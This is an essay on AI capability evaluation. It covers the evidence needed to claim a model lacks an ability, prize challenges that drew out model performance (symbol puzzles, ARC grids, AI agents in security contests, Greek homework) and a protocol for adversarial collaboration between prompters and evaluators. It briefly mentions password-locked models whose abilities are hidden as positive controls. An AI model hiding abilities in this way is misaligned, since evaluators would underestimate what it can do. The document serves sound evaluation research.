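Kirgis and colleagues call their results "early evidence", but the team's post about the study is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. That claim is too strong for a study of two research questions and two models.

### From a failed prompt to an impossible task

The claims in this table get stronger from top to bottom. Each claim except the last needs its own evidence as well as the evidence above it.

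| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model failed under this prompt | The exact model, prompt and settings, and a check that the question had an answer and the scoring worked |
| The model rarely succeeds under this prompt | Independent repeats, with the bound they support |
| The model failed despite serious elicitation | Different kinds of prompt, suitable tools and budget, and transcripts that show why it failed |
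| The model probably lacks the ability | Positive controls on similar tasks, several methods that level off at the same score, fine-tuning where possible, and an attempt by a second team |
| Today's models lack the ability | The same for the leading models of several developers, each with a scaffold that suits it, and a date |
| This kind of system can't do it | A proof, or a well-tested explanation that also applies to larger and later models, with its conditions stated |

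Lacker's nonsense questions support the first claim in the table. Apple's 25 attempts per puzzle support the second, for puzzles with a solution short enough to fit in the answer. Kirgis and colleagues can make the third claim about Opus 4.8 on their two questions. They can't yet make the fourth, mainly because nobody has shown that their set-up would reveal research ability in a model that has it. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol begins to support the fifth.

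Repeating the same prompt can never support a claim beyond the second row. A proof can establish the claim in the last row without any runs, but only under the conditions it assumes.

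## Open challenges in which outsiders tried to make the model succeed

A claim that a model lacks an ability is stronger if a second team has tried to bring the ability out. An easy way to find such a team is to announce an open challenge with a prize. Entrants bring their own methods, and the prize gives them a reason to want the model to succeed. Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders got high scores this way on a symbol puzzle, a set of grid puzzles and two security contests. But nobody won a prize for getting Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a short piece of Greek homework, although its Greek seems to have been good enough.

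### The A::B puzzle

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". He wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, and that the models' failure proved they couldn't reason outside their training data. *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a prediction market question, reproduces the post.

The puzzle has four symbols: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. (Taelin calls them tokens, but they aren't the tokens that a model reads.) As Taelin explains in *GPTs dumb*, the player looks for neighbours whose # signs face each other. If their letters match, both symbols vanish. If the letters differ, the symbols swap places. The example in his post was `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, which takes seven steps:

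1. `A# B# #A B# B# #A #B` (the third and fourth symbols swap)
2. `A# #A B# B# B# #A #B` (the same `#A` moves left again)
3. `B# B# B# #A #B` (`A#` and `#A` vanish)
4. `B# B# #A B# #B` (`B#` and `#A` swap)
5. `B# B# #A` (`B#` and `#B` vanish)
6. `B# #A B#` (`B#` and `#A` swap)
7. `#A B# B#` (they swap once more, and no # signs face each other now)

Each step is easy, but one slip ruins the answer. Taelin, in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, offered $10,000 for a prompt that could solve random instances with 12 symbols at least 90% of the time. These take at most 36 steps and, by his count, 6 on average. He set these rules:

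- Entrants could use any public model with the transformer design, but couldn't train it on the problem.
- The prompt could contain anything, including worked examples, code and research papers, up to 8,000 tokens.
- The model had to solve the puzzle in a single answer of up to 32,000 tokens, without running code or using the internet.
- A winning prompt had to solve 45 of 50 instances.

Entrants first posted a hash of their prompt, a short code calculated from its text. On the day of the deadline they revealed the prompt, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the prompt hadn't changed. The earliest valid entry would win, and posting a hash let entrants record when they had entered without showing rivals their prompt.

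According to Smol AI's *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, leading models solved about 10% of instances at first, but entrants passed 90% within 48 hours. The winner was a user called futuristfrog.

### What Taelin conceded

Critics accused Taelin of moving the goalposts, because models could already solve the example with 7 symbols. He replied that he had never meant the example to be the challenge, apologised to people who had read it that way, and called his original statement "absolutely wrong". He also pointed out that 7 symbols allow only about 16,000 sequences, so a prompt could list every solution. Such a list wouldn't fit in 8,000 tokens, but 12 symbols are still a better test because they allow almost 17 million sequences (4¹²), far too many to list in any prompt.

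He also wrote, before anyone had won, that he had chosen 12 symbols to make a solution possible. But he maintained that no model of this kind would ever manage 20 symbols, which take up to 100 steps, without running code. His $10,000 bet was therefore on a much narrower claim than the one he cared about, which was that such models can't carry out long symbolic manipulations. He didn't think a win with 12 symbols would disprove that.

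The threshold of 45 out of 50 left a lot to luck. A prompt with a true success rate of 90% would reach it only about 62% of the time, so someone who had met Taelin's stated standard could easily lose. A prompt with a true rate of 85% would pass about 22% of the time. Taelin also let people enter as often as they liked. If someone submitted five different prompts, each with a true rate of 85%, at least one would have a 71% chance of passing, assuming the results were independent.

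Entrants gave their models a lot of help. Meta-Sean (2024) wrote the rules out as a Python function for Claude 3 Opus to follow by hand, and told it to "surpass your limits right here right now". Such a prompt can test Taelin's main doubt, which was whether a model can follow a procedure for many steps, but it doesn't address his remark that children would learn the puzzle from a few lines. A commenter on the prediction market called the solution "comically long". That market sets a much stricter test, in which GPT-5 must solve instances of at least 20 symbols with Taelin's original text as its only prompt and no tools.

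Under the rules, a prompt could also qualify for the prize by teaching the model a shortcut that skips all the swapping Taelin wanted to test. The model would pair each `#A` with the nearest unpaired `A#` before it, like brackets, and delete the pairs, then do the same with the B's. The answer is whatever remains, with `#A` and `#B` moved to the front and the order otherwise unchanged.

### Arguments over the smaller prize

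Taelin then offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that could solve 10 of 12 instances. A user called choltha won with a run that cost $2.76. Another user, ismellpillows, had solved 11 of the 12 for $1.85, and had posted the hash before the deadline but the test results after it. The two disagreed about whether the deadline applied to the prompt or to the test. Choltha also said that the winning prompt was essentially a third user's work.

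Other entries failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the puzzle. One prompt solved 8 of 12 instances, and three of its four failures happened because the model hit an output limit of 4,096 tokens, far below the 32,000 that Taelin allowed. Another entrant's prompt had worked in ChatGPT, apparently because ChatGPT had run code. Choltha's own run used about 9,000 tokens of input per instance. This may have exceeded the 8,000-token prompt limit, but models divide text into tokens differently, and the rules didn't specify which model's count to use.

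### Outside entries to ARC-AGI-Pub

In June 2024, ARC Prize opened a public leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for a set of puzzles that predates the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses.

ARC-AGI-Pub set generous limits. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* explains that entrants could use any public model for up to 12 hours and spend up to $10,000, or $20 for each of the 500 puzzles. The answers to 400 of the puzzles weren't on the internet, so nobody could look them up.

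According to the entrant, the best language models at the time scored only 18% by themselves, while people could easily reach 85%. Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on password-locked models, had reached 43% by building a system around a model. The entrant raised the record to 53.6% with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

His system prompted Sonnet to write short Python programs that might turn the first grid into the second. It ran each program on the example pairs, kept the ones that came closest, and prompted Sonnet to improve them. It could try up to 500 programs per puzzle. The examples come with every puzzle, and a person would check a guess against them too, so the system had no more access to answers than other solvers did.

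The entrant found that the wording of the instructions for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, though the choice of worked example mattered more. He also tested whether revising programs was better than writing them all at once. With 200 requests to the model per puzzle, revision solved 45 of 60 practice puzzles and a single round solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

These scores showed that 18% was a poor guide to what people could get out of such models. The entrant still thought that language models only make educated guesses and don't reason, and that his system worked because guesses about these puzzles are easy to check. He saw a narrower weakness in the models, which was that they were poor at judging their own guesses when no program could do it for them. Later models have far surpassed his 53.6% on these puzzles.

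### Two security contests

Security evaluators have also underestimated models. GPT-4o had scored up to 40% on one set of security exercises before a team at Palisade Research raised its score to 92% in five weeks. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes Palisade's attempt to get such improvements from outsiders.

Researchers organised AI tracks at two Capture the Flag contests in March 2025. Teams in these contests solve security problems, each of which hides a "flag", a piece of text that proves they solved it. The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had 403 registered teams and lasted 48 hours. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 8,129 human teams and ran for six days.

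| Agent | Who entered it | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 (rank) | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security start-up | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | A team from a leading AI lab | 19 (30th) | – |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 (33rd) | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | – |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual entry | 14 (65th) | – |
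| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Aider | Palisade | – | 3 (2,953rd) |

CAI finished in the top 5% of the first contest. In the second, it placed 859th out of 8,129, which Petrov and Volkov describe as the top 10%, though it is closer to 10.6%. They estimate that AI agents in the second contest could solve about half of the challenges that take a typical participant an hour.

The first contest gives little reason to prefer outsiders to an in-house team. Palisade's own entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt for this kind of contest, solved as many challenges as the best outsider. In the second contest, CAI solved four times as many as Palisade's best agent. But about two thirds of those challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its software to do. Crowdsourcing helped here because another team had already built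 what Palisade lacked. Petrov and Volkov don't report whether the two agents used the same model, so a difference in models could also explain part of the gap.

Petrov and Volkov write that the AI teams did much better than expected. They had tried to set the difficulty of the first contest so that React&Plan, their older agent, would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14 of 20, so the challenges may have been easier than intended.

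A contest rank can also understate an agent's ability. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI* that their agent was in 22nd place after the first three hours of Cyber Apocalypse. They then stopped taking an active part and hundreds of teams overtook it, so its final rank partly reflects their decision to stop.

### Whether bounties are cheap

Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for getting the most out of a model. Organisers already hold hundreds of security contests a year, so a government agency could pay for AI tracks at some of them. Palisade's prize pool was only $7,500. AI companies could compare the results of these tracks with their own tests.

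The entrants' work was worth far more than the prize money. The team behind CAI had spent about 500 hours developing its software and won $750, or $1.50 an hour, though it presumably had other uses for the software. Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours and solved as many challenges as CAI in the first contest, so a good entry needn't take 500 hours. But prizes this small attract people only if they have other reasons to enter.

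Many of those invited to an open challenge don't enter. Palisade invited nine security start-ups, three groups of researchers and two leading AI labs, and only one research group and one lab accepted. The start-up behind CAI and the individual entrants joined without a targeted invitation. If the AI teams had done badly, Palisade would have struggled to tell whether the models were weak or the best prompters had not entered. An unclaimed bounty is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, although a bounty can reveal an ability that a developer has missed.

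### Greek homework that nobody could check

On 7 April 2026, in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, Daniel Filan asked people who knew no Greek to get a perfect answer from Claude Opus 4.6 on an exercise from his Ancient Greek textbook. Filan, an AI safety researcher, had been studying the language for a week. In the exercise, students fill blanks in a passage from a list of words. Claude kept making mistakes, but it could correct them if Filan hinted at what they were.

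Entrants could send Filan a prompt or an answer, and he would tell them whether it was right. They could give Claude every Greek textbook, or have it teach them Greek. Telling Claude the correct answer was cheating, and Filan also discouraged showing it wrong answers. When someone asked how to check an answer before sending it, he replied that they mostly couldn't, and that this was the whole point. He wanted to imitate a situation in which an AI knows how to do a task, but the person who needs it done can't tell whether the AI has done it.

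After nobody had succeeded for over a week, he added a prize of $100 and a textbook. In the end he received a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 was right.

Filan's *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* explains that the problem was accents. Some Greek words change their accents depending on the next word. The word for "island" is νῆσος, but "it is an island" is νῆσός ἐστιν, with an extra accent on the last syllable of νῆσος. Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others.

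Filan's best evidence that the model had learned the rules came from translation. When he gave it an English version of the passage and asked for Ancient Greek, it got all the accents right, though it made a different mistake, similar to confusing "a" with "an". The translation served as a positive control for the accents because the exercise needed the same ones in the same passage, even if writing Greek and completing an exercise are different abilities.

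### Twenty failures with the same blind spot

Most entrants either asked Claude to check its work or had it write many answers and choose the best. These strategies seemed to Filan to do worse on average than giving Claude the plain exercise with extended thinking switched on. Claude hardly ever identified accents as something to check, and it never produced the correct form of some words, so often none of the answers it could choose from were right.

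Asking other models to check the answer didn't help either. One person gave an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude, ChatGPT and another Gemini session, and all three approved it, though by Filan's rules one word was missing an accent. Gemini had correctly added that accent to a form of the same word in the previous sentence.

One experienced entrant, Greenblatt, had once held the ARC-AGI-Pub record. He spent about $100 running a system of Claude agents on the exercise and got it wrong. Another person spent two hours on it, then learned the answer from Filan, and after 15 more minutes still didn't know how to build a scaffold that would work on similar problems.

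These failures are informative because there is good evidence that the model had the ability. Suppose someone knew only that 20 people had tried and failed, and guessed that each attempt had an independent 20% chance of revealing the ability if the model had it. The chance that all 20 attempts would miss it would be about 1%, so starting from even odds, that person would be about 99% confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the exercise. Their mistake would be treating the attempts as independent when so many of them relied on Claude to notice its own errors.

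The results also show how much it helps to know the answer. Filan could repair Claude's work because he knew what to ask about and when to stop. One entrant failed, learned the correct answer, and then got Opus 4.6 to produce it, apparently without giving it away. He had told the model that it could use many more tokens and that the grader was "maximally strict". Filan gave him partial credit.

### The newer model and the end of the challenge

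Anthropic released Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. Filan tried it on the exercise, saw it fail, and concluded that his challenge was still open. He later found he hadn't properly turned on its "adaptive thinking" setting, which lets it reason before answering. With the setting on, Opus 4.7 got everything right on the first attempt. Filan had nearly recorded a failure caused by his own settings, which is the kind of mistake prompters complain about.

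He guessed that the new model might divide Greek into more helpful tokens, or might just be more capable in general. A commenter on the retrospective compared the tokens and found that the two models split the Greek words almost identically, so tokenization probably doesn't explain the difference.

The challenge rules named Opus 4.6, but several entrants, and for a while Filan himself, thought the newer Opus 4.7 was allowed. People posted correct answers from Opus 4.7, and Filan declared the challenge solved before withdrawing it. He gave $50 to the first person to solve it with Opus 4.7.

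At least one person had also complained that it was unfair to expect changed accents in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Filan answered that other exercises in the book require students to change the words, and that Opus 4.6 already changed some accents without being asked. A day after the announcement, he had told entrants that the Greek must contain no errors. They could pass this on to Claude, so an unclear exercise doesn't fully excuse the failures.

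Filan suggested two strategies that nobody seems to have tried. Claude could translate the passage into English and back, or it could teach the entrant enough Greek to check the answer. Filan had learned that much Greek in about a week. He thought both strategies would probably have worked, but he already knew what was wrong. He also considered testing prompts on a second, unpublished exercise, but decided that running them and judging what counted as cheating would be too much work.

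### When a failed entry means something

| Challenge | Who set the rules | Incentive | Held-out items | Limits on help | What losing meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A::B | Taelin, who doubted the models | $10,000, then $2,500 for the cheapest prompt | Random instances | 8,000-token prompt, one answer, no running code | The prompt fell short of 45 out of 50, possibly by bad luck |
| ARC-AGI-Pub | ARC Prize | A place on the leaderboard | 400 puzzles not on the internet | Public models, $10,000, 12 hours | The method didn't beat the record within the budget |
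| Security contests | Palisade and the contest company Hack The Box | $7,500 prize pool for the first contest | Contest challenges, the same for people and AI | Agents had to work without human help | A low rank, sometimes because a team stopped early or lacked suitable software |
| Ancient Greek | Filan, who could check the answers | $100 and a textbook | None: one exercise, with unpublished answers | No knowledge of Greek, no answers in the prompt | The entrant hadn't brought out knowledge the model seems to have had |

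Outsiders did well when they could check their own results. A short program can solve any A::B puzzle, the grid puzzles came with examples, and a flag proves that a security challenge is solved. Only the entrants in Filan's Greek challenge had no such check. Four challenges are too few to establish a rule, and the Greek prize was also by far the smallest. But if the pattern is real, the subject of a safety test matters. A criminal trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Someone asking a model for a medical opinion, like Filan's entrants, has little way to check the answer.

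All four challenges rewarded success and paid nothing for a careful account of a failure. Some people shared failed attempts anyway, and Filan summarised the strategies he had seen, but nobody had to record how many prompts they had tried or why they gave up. If Taelin's deadline had passed without a winner, he could have said that his claim had survived a $10,000 challenge, but not how hard anyone had tried to win it.

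## What a fair collaboration between prompters and evaluators would require

Taelin wrote the rules of his challenge alone, and people argued about them afterwards. Psychologists can reduce such arguments through adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who predict different results design a study together and accept its rules before anyone collects data.

### A dispute about the word "and"

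The psychologist Daniel Kahneman became the method's best-known advocate. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he traces his interest to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about an effect in visual perception. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory. When she finally designed a test of his theory and he lost, he explained the result away too.

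Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they see an unwelcome result. They find it much easier to think of an excuse for an unexpected result after they have seen it.

Kahneman's later collaboration with Ralph Hertwig resembles an argument about prompts. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People made the same mistake when different groups estimated how many women like Linda fitted each description. Hertwig blamed the wording. He thought some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as including women who were only one or the other, just as "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only friends or only colleagues.

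Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, compared "and" with "and are", a clumsier phrase that is hard to misread. Hertwig predicted that "and are" would remove the mistake, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers acted as a neutral arbiter and collected the data. The table gives the average estimates, out of 100 people like Linda:

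| Experiment | Other descriptions to judge | "Bank tellers" | Both, with "and" | Both, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. Nobody had expected the other descriptions to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid it under some conditions. A 2021 replication with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found the mistake again with the Linda story. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in the FORRT replication database, the replication found no support for Hertwig's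 explanation and did not find the mistake with a second story, about a man called James.

Mellers and colleagues also published a set of rules, partly based on what had gone wrong in their own project. The main ones are:

- The arbiter settles disputes, controls the data and records each side's predictions.
- Each side says which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect.
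- Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.
- Everyone publishes together. If they still disagree, they write separate discussions of a length fixed in advance.
- The work has deadlines, and if one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.

They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

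### How often opponents change their minds

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the other side more than their own. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

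One participant said people "just open" their minds "a little wider." An arbiter who had worked on several projects thought the results hadn't justified more than that, because they usually showed that both sides had exaggerated.

Most participants found the method harder than ordinary research, but 27 of the 29 would do it again, and none thought the work was worse than their other studies. These results probably make the method look better than it is, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard from nobody who had started a project and failed to finish it.

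Collaborating with an opponent may produce a better test even if nobody changes their mind. Kahneman thought that researchers unknowingly choose experiments likely to support their own theory, while an opponent pushes for ones likely to contradict it. In all three of his experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that were wrong.

### Two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) used the method on a much larger scale in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

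Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as a pass or fail. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for up to 1.5 seconds.

The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the second burst was generally missing. The recordings did pick up strong prefrontal responses when the same images appeared, and responses in other brain areas when they disappeared. Given these positive controls, weak instruments can't easily explain the missing burst. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the synchronisation was brief.

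Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict, and each side wrote its own discussion. Supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim, though they accepted that the results did not support the synchronisation prediction. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data. Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. Both sides kept their theories, but readers can at least check each side's explanations against the predictions it made beforehand.

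An agreement between two teams doesn't bind everyone else who cares about the result. The quarrel here had started two years earlier, when the researchers announced their first results. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that some scientists thought the experiments hadn't meaningfully tested the differences between the theories. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* commented that if integrated information theory hadn't won, its rival "certainly did worse". In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls 2023 a particularly low point in a sometimes acrimonious debate.

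### Proposals to use the method on AI

A short search found no published plan for an adversarial collaboration between prompters and sceptical evaluators over what a model can do, though one may exist. Several proposals come close:

- *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (2012) suggests evaluating language models through a contest between three participants with different jobs. It warns that cheating is possible unless one participant has data that the other two can't get, which is also the reason for keeping test questions sealed.
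- *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI* is a forum post about whether AI threatens human survival. It doesn't concern tests of particular abilities.
- Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, have language models argue for rival psychological theories and propose experiments to separate them.
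- Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, examine whether language models can help human opponents design a test.

The last two use AI to settle other disputes. A trial of a model's abilities therefore has to draw on psychology and neuroscience, and on past mistakes in testing AI.

### A protocol in ten steps

The table shows which steps have a precedent and which are inferences from the disputes over AI tests.

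| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a claim that can fail | The consciousness test |
| 2. Record both sides' predictions | Kahneman's rules and the consciousness test |
| 3. List the permitted help | Inference |
| 4. Fix the model version, tools, token budget, hours and money | Research on unstable models for the version, inference for the rest |
| 5. Separate development instances from sealed ones | The consciousness test and METR's guidelines |
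| 6. Have a neutral party run and score the test | Kahneman's rules and the consciousness test |
| 7. Test people and a weaker model too | Inference |
| 8. Set a stopping rule | Kahneman's rules for follow-ups and deadlines, inference for the single sealed run |
| 9. Agree what each result will show | The consciousness test and a study of AI judges |
| 10. Publish every attempt | Kahneman's rules for joint publication, inference for the full record |

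In a harder version of the ferry task, for example, the model receives a shuffled timetable of 400 boats between several islands. It must find the earliest arrival time for a passenger who has to change boats twice, without running code. Prompters think the model can do this, and evaluators think it can't.

The two sides should first agree on a claim that could turn out to be false. "The model can't plan" is too vague to test, because the evaluators could always say that a success didn't involve real planning. "The model can't solve most of these ferry timetables" can be tested, but a claim that narrow may be one neither side cares about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that the search for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises that affect only peripheral predictions. Each side should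 therefore write down how much the ferry result would change its view of planning in general.

**Step 2.** Each side gives the arbiter the score it expects and the score that would change its mind. The prompters might expect 90 out of 100 and the evaluators 10. If both expect about 50, they don't disagree about this task and should choose another. Each side also explains how it would interpret the result it least expects. This brings out some of the excuses early enough to test them. If the evaluators say that a high score might come from memorised timetables, the arbiter can use timetables for invented islands.

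**Step 3.** The two sides can use the earlier ranking of help, which runs from a clearer format to picking out the right answer, to list what help is allowed. Here the question is whether the model can carry out a long search, so they might allow a description of the search method and a worked example from another timetable. They would ban hints about a particular timetable and any selection by someone who knows the answer. The arbiter reads the final prompt before the sealed test, and after that nobody can object to help that the list allowed.

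**Step 4.** A company can change a model without changing its name. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that even a preregistered study got unreliable measurements from models on shared endpoints, which are servers that many customers use at once. An arbiter can avoid this by running an open-weight model on a private computer, but many leading models aren't available that way. For those, the arbiter should run the same few timetables repeatedly at the start and end of the trial to check whether the results change. The limits on tokens, hours and money define what both sides accept as a serious attempt. Without them, the prompters could blame any failure on too little effort, and the evaluators could dismiss any success because it took too much.

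**Step 5.** Prompters need separate timetables for development and for the final test, because the best of many prompts is often just lucky. Researchers in the consciousness test divided their data in a similar way, using a third of the data from two of their three recording methods to improve their analysis and keeping the rest for the final test. Suppose prompters try 30 prompts, each of which solves 70% of timetables. If the results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one prompt will solve 34 or more of 40 development timetables, or 85%. On 100 new timetables, a prompt with the same 70% success rate has only a 1.6% chance of solving at least 80. The arbiter can generate the final test's timetables after receiving the final prompt, so nobody can leak them to the prompters beforehand.

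**Step 6.** Both sides first check the marking program with replies such as "14:05" and "five past two", and confirm that every timetable has a solution. In the Apple dispute, nobody outside the team could make these checks before publication. The arbiter then runs the test, and the program marks the answers. People can influence results without meaning to. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that she hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results. Other teams can repeat the scoring from the saved replies, much as *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* plans for several laboratories and the theorists to cross-check its analyses.

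People solving the timetables with pencil and paper should get the same instructions and practice as the model. If they solve only 60, a pass mark of 80 holds the model to a higher standard than people met. Running a weaker model with the same prompt is a check for solution leakage. The arbiter should also run the evaluators' original prompt on the sealed timetables, because the difference between its score and the prompters' score is a minimum estimate of the elicitation gap.

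**Step 8.** The prompters may submit early but must stop when their hours run out. They get one run on the sealed timetables, since repeated runs would give them more chances to get lucky. Following Kahneman's rules, each side can then propose one follow-up on new timetables. After that the trial ends, even if the losing side has another idea.

**Step 9.** The agreement should define an inconclusive result as well as a win for either side. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a study of language models that judge investment advice, did this when testing whether the judges would mark down short but correct answers. If the short answers scored within 0.3 points of ordinary ones, the judges were rewarding substance. A drop of more than 0.5 points meant they favoured long answers, and anything in between was inconclusive. Without a middle category, one side would lose because of a difference that might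 be due to chance.

**Step 10.** The final article should include every prompt, its development score, the hours spent on it and the transcripts. If the prompters fail, readers need this record to judge how likely their effort was to reveal the ability. If they succeed, readers can check it for leaked answers. The arbiter should have the right to publish even if one side withdraws. Otherwise, a side that expects to lose could stop the trial.

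### The ferry trial in numbers

The three prompters get 40 development timetables and 60 hours of work, 20 for each person. They work separately for the first half, so that one person's bad idea doesn't mislead all three. The model may produce up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and the prompters may spend up to $3,000 on computation. The arbiter then runs their final prompt once on each of 100 sealed timetables. A score of 80 or more counts as success, 20 or fewer as failure, and anything in between as undecided.

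The chance of each verdict depends on the prompt's true success rate, meaning the share it would solve if the arbiter could test it on an unlimited number of such timetables:

| True success rate | Success | Undecided | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 56% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 98.4% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
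| 30% | under 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 44% | 56% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If a wrong verdict means calling a prompt a success when it solves half the timetables or fewer, or a failure when it solves at least half, the chance of one is at most about one in a billion. The wide undecided zone makes these mistakes very rare, but it also leaves many trials without a winner. With limits of 60 and 40, a prompt that solves exactly half would be judged a success or a failure about 6% of the time.

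These calculations cover only the role of luck in the sealed test. A model that has the ability can also fail because the prompters never find a prompt that works. Suppose that 60 hours is enough to find one 90% of the time, and that the model scores close to zero otherwise. It would then wrongly fail about 10% of the time, and adding more sealed timetables wouldn't help. To estimate this risk, the arbiter could give the same prompters a positive control, such as a model whose trainers have hidden a similar ability behind a password.

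Here is how the two sides might interpret three possible scores.

Suppose the model solves 91 of the 100 timetables. This is a success, and the prompt's true success rate is probably between 84% and 95%. With the evaluators' original prompt, the model solves 38 of the same timetables. People solve 87, and a weaker model with the winning prompt solves 4. The evaluators withdraw their claim, and the elicitation gap was at least 53 points. They can still say that a passenger who types a simple question will usually get a wrong answer. If the weaker model had solved 85, both sides would need to check whether the prompt was supplying most of the solution.

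**The model solves 12.** The prompters withdraw their claim that the model can do the task with this much help. The prompt's true success rate is probably between 7% and 20%. The transcripts show that the model usually skips some boats, and with the same prompt it solves 95 of 100 timetables that have only 40 boats, so it understood the question and the scoring worked. On the scale in the earlier section, this supports the claim that the model failed despite serious elicitation, but not yet the stronger claim that it probably lacks the ability.

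If the model solves 57 of the 100 journeys, the result is undecided and neither side may claim a win. The arbiter notices that the model solved 49 of the 52 journeys ending before midnight but only 8 of the 48 ending after. The prompters propose a follow-up that adds a sentence about times after midnight to the prompt, and the evaluators propose one with 800 boats. Both follow-ups need new sealed timetables, because the midnight pattern is only a guess until it appears in data that nobody used to find it.

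### Who pays

At $100 an hour, the prompters' time would cost $6,000. The arbiter, the human participants and the computing might bring the total for the ferry trial to $20,000 or $30,000. By comparison, according to Kahneman, the Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five collaborations about consciousness, an average of $4 million each.

Finding a funder who doesn't care about the result may be harder. A developer could still pay, as long as it gave the money to the arbiter in advance and had no power over publication. OpenAI had such power over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A journal could also accept the study based on its methods, before anyone has data. Isch and colleagues recommend this because adversarial collaborations tend to produce cautious results that reviewers might find dull.

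Prompters should receive their hourly pay whether or not the model succeeds. A bonus if the model passes the sealed test would give them a reason to try hard, and the arbiter could withhold part of the pay until their records are complete.

### Models that disappear before publication

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for the consciousness test in February 2023, and the full results came out in April 2025. On that schedule, the ferry model would be several generations old by publication. But 60 hours of prompting and 100 sealed timetables would take only a few weeks, and the team could post the results as soon as the arbiter had checked them.

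Another option is to fix the prompts before the model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register their prompts and run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't tune the prompts to that model. The proposal is meant to stop researchers from adjusting prompts until a language model labels their data the way they want. The paper tests it on tasks with no real effect to find.

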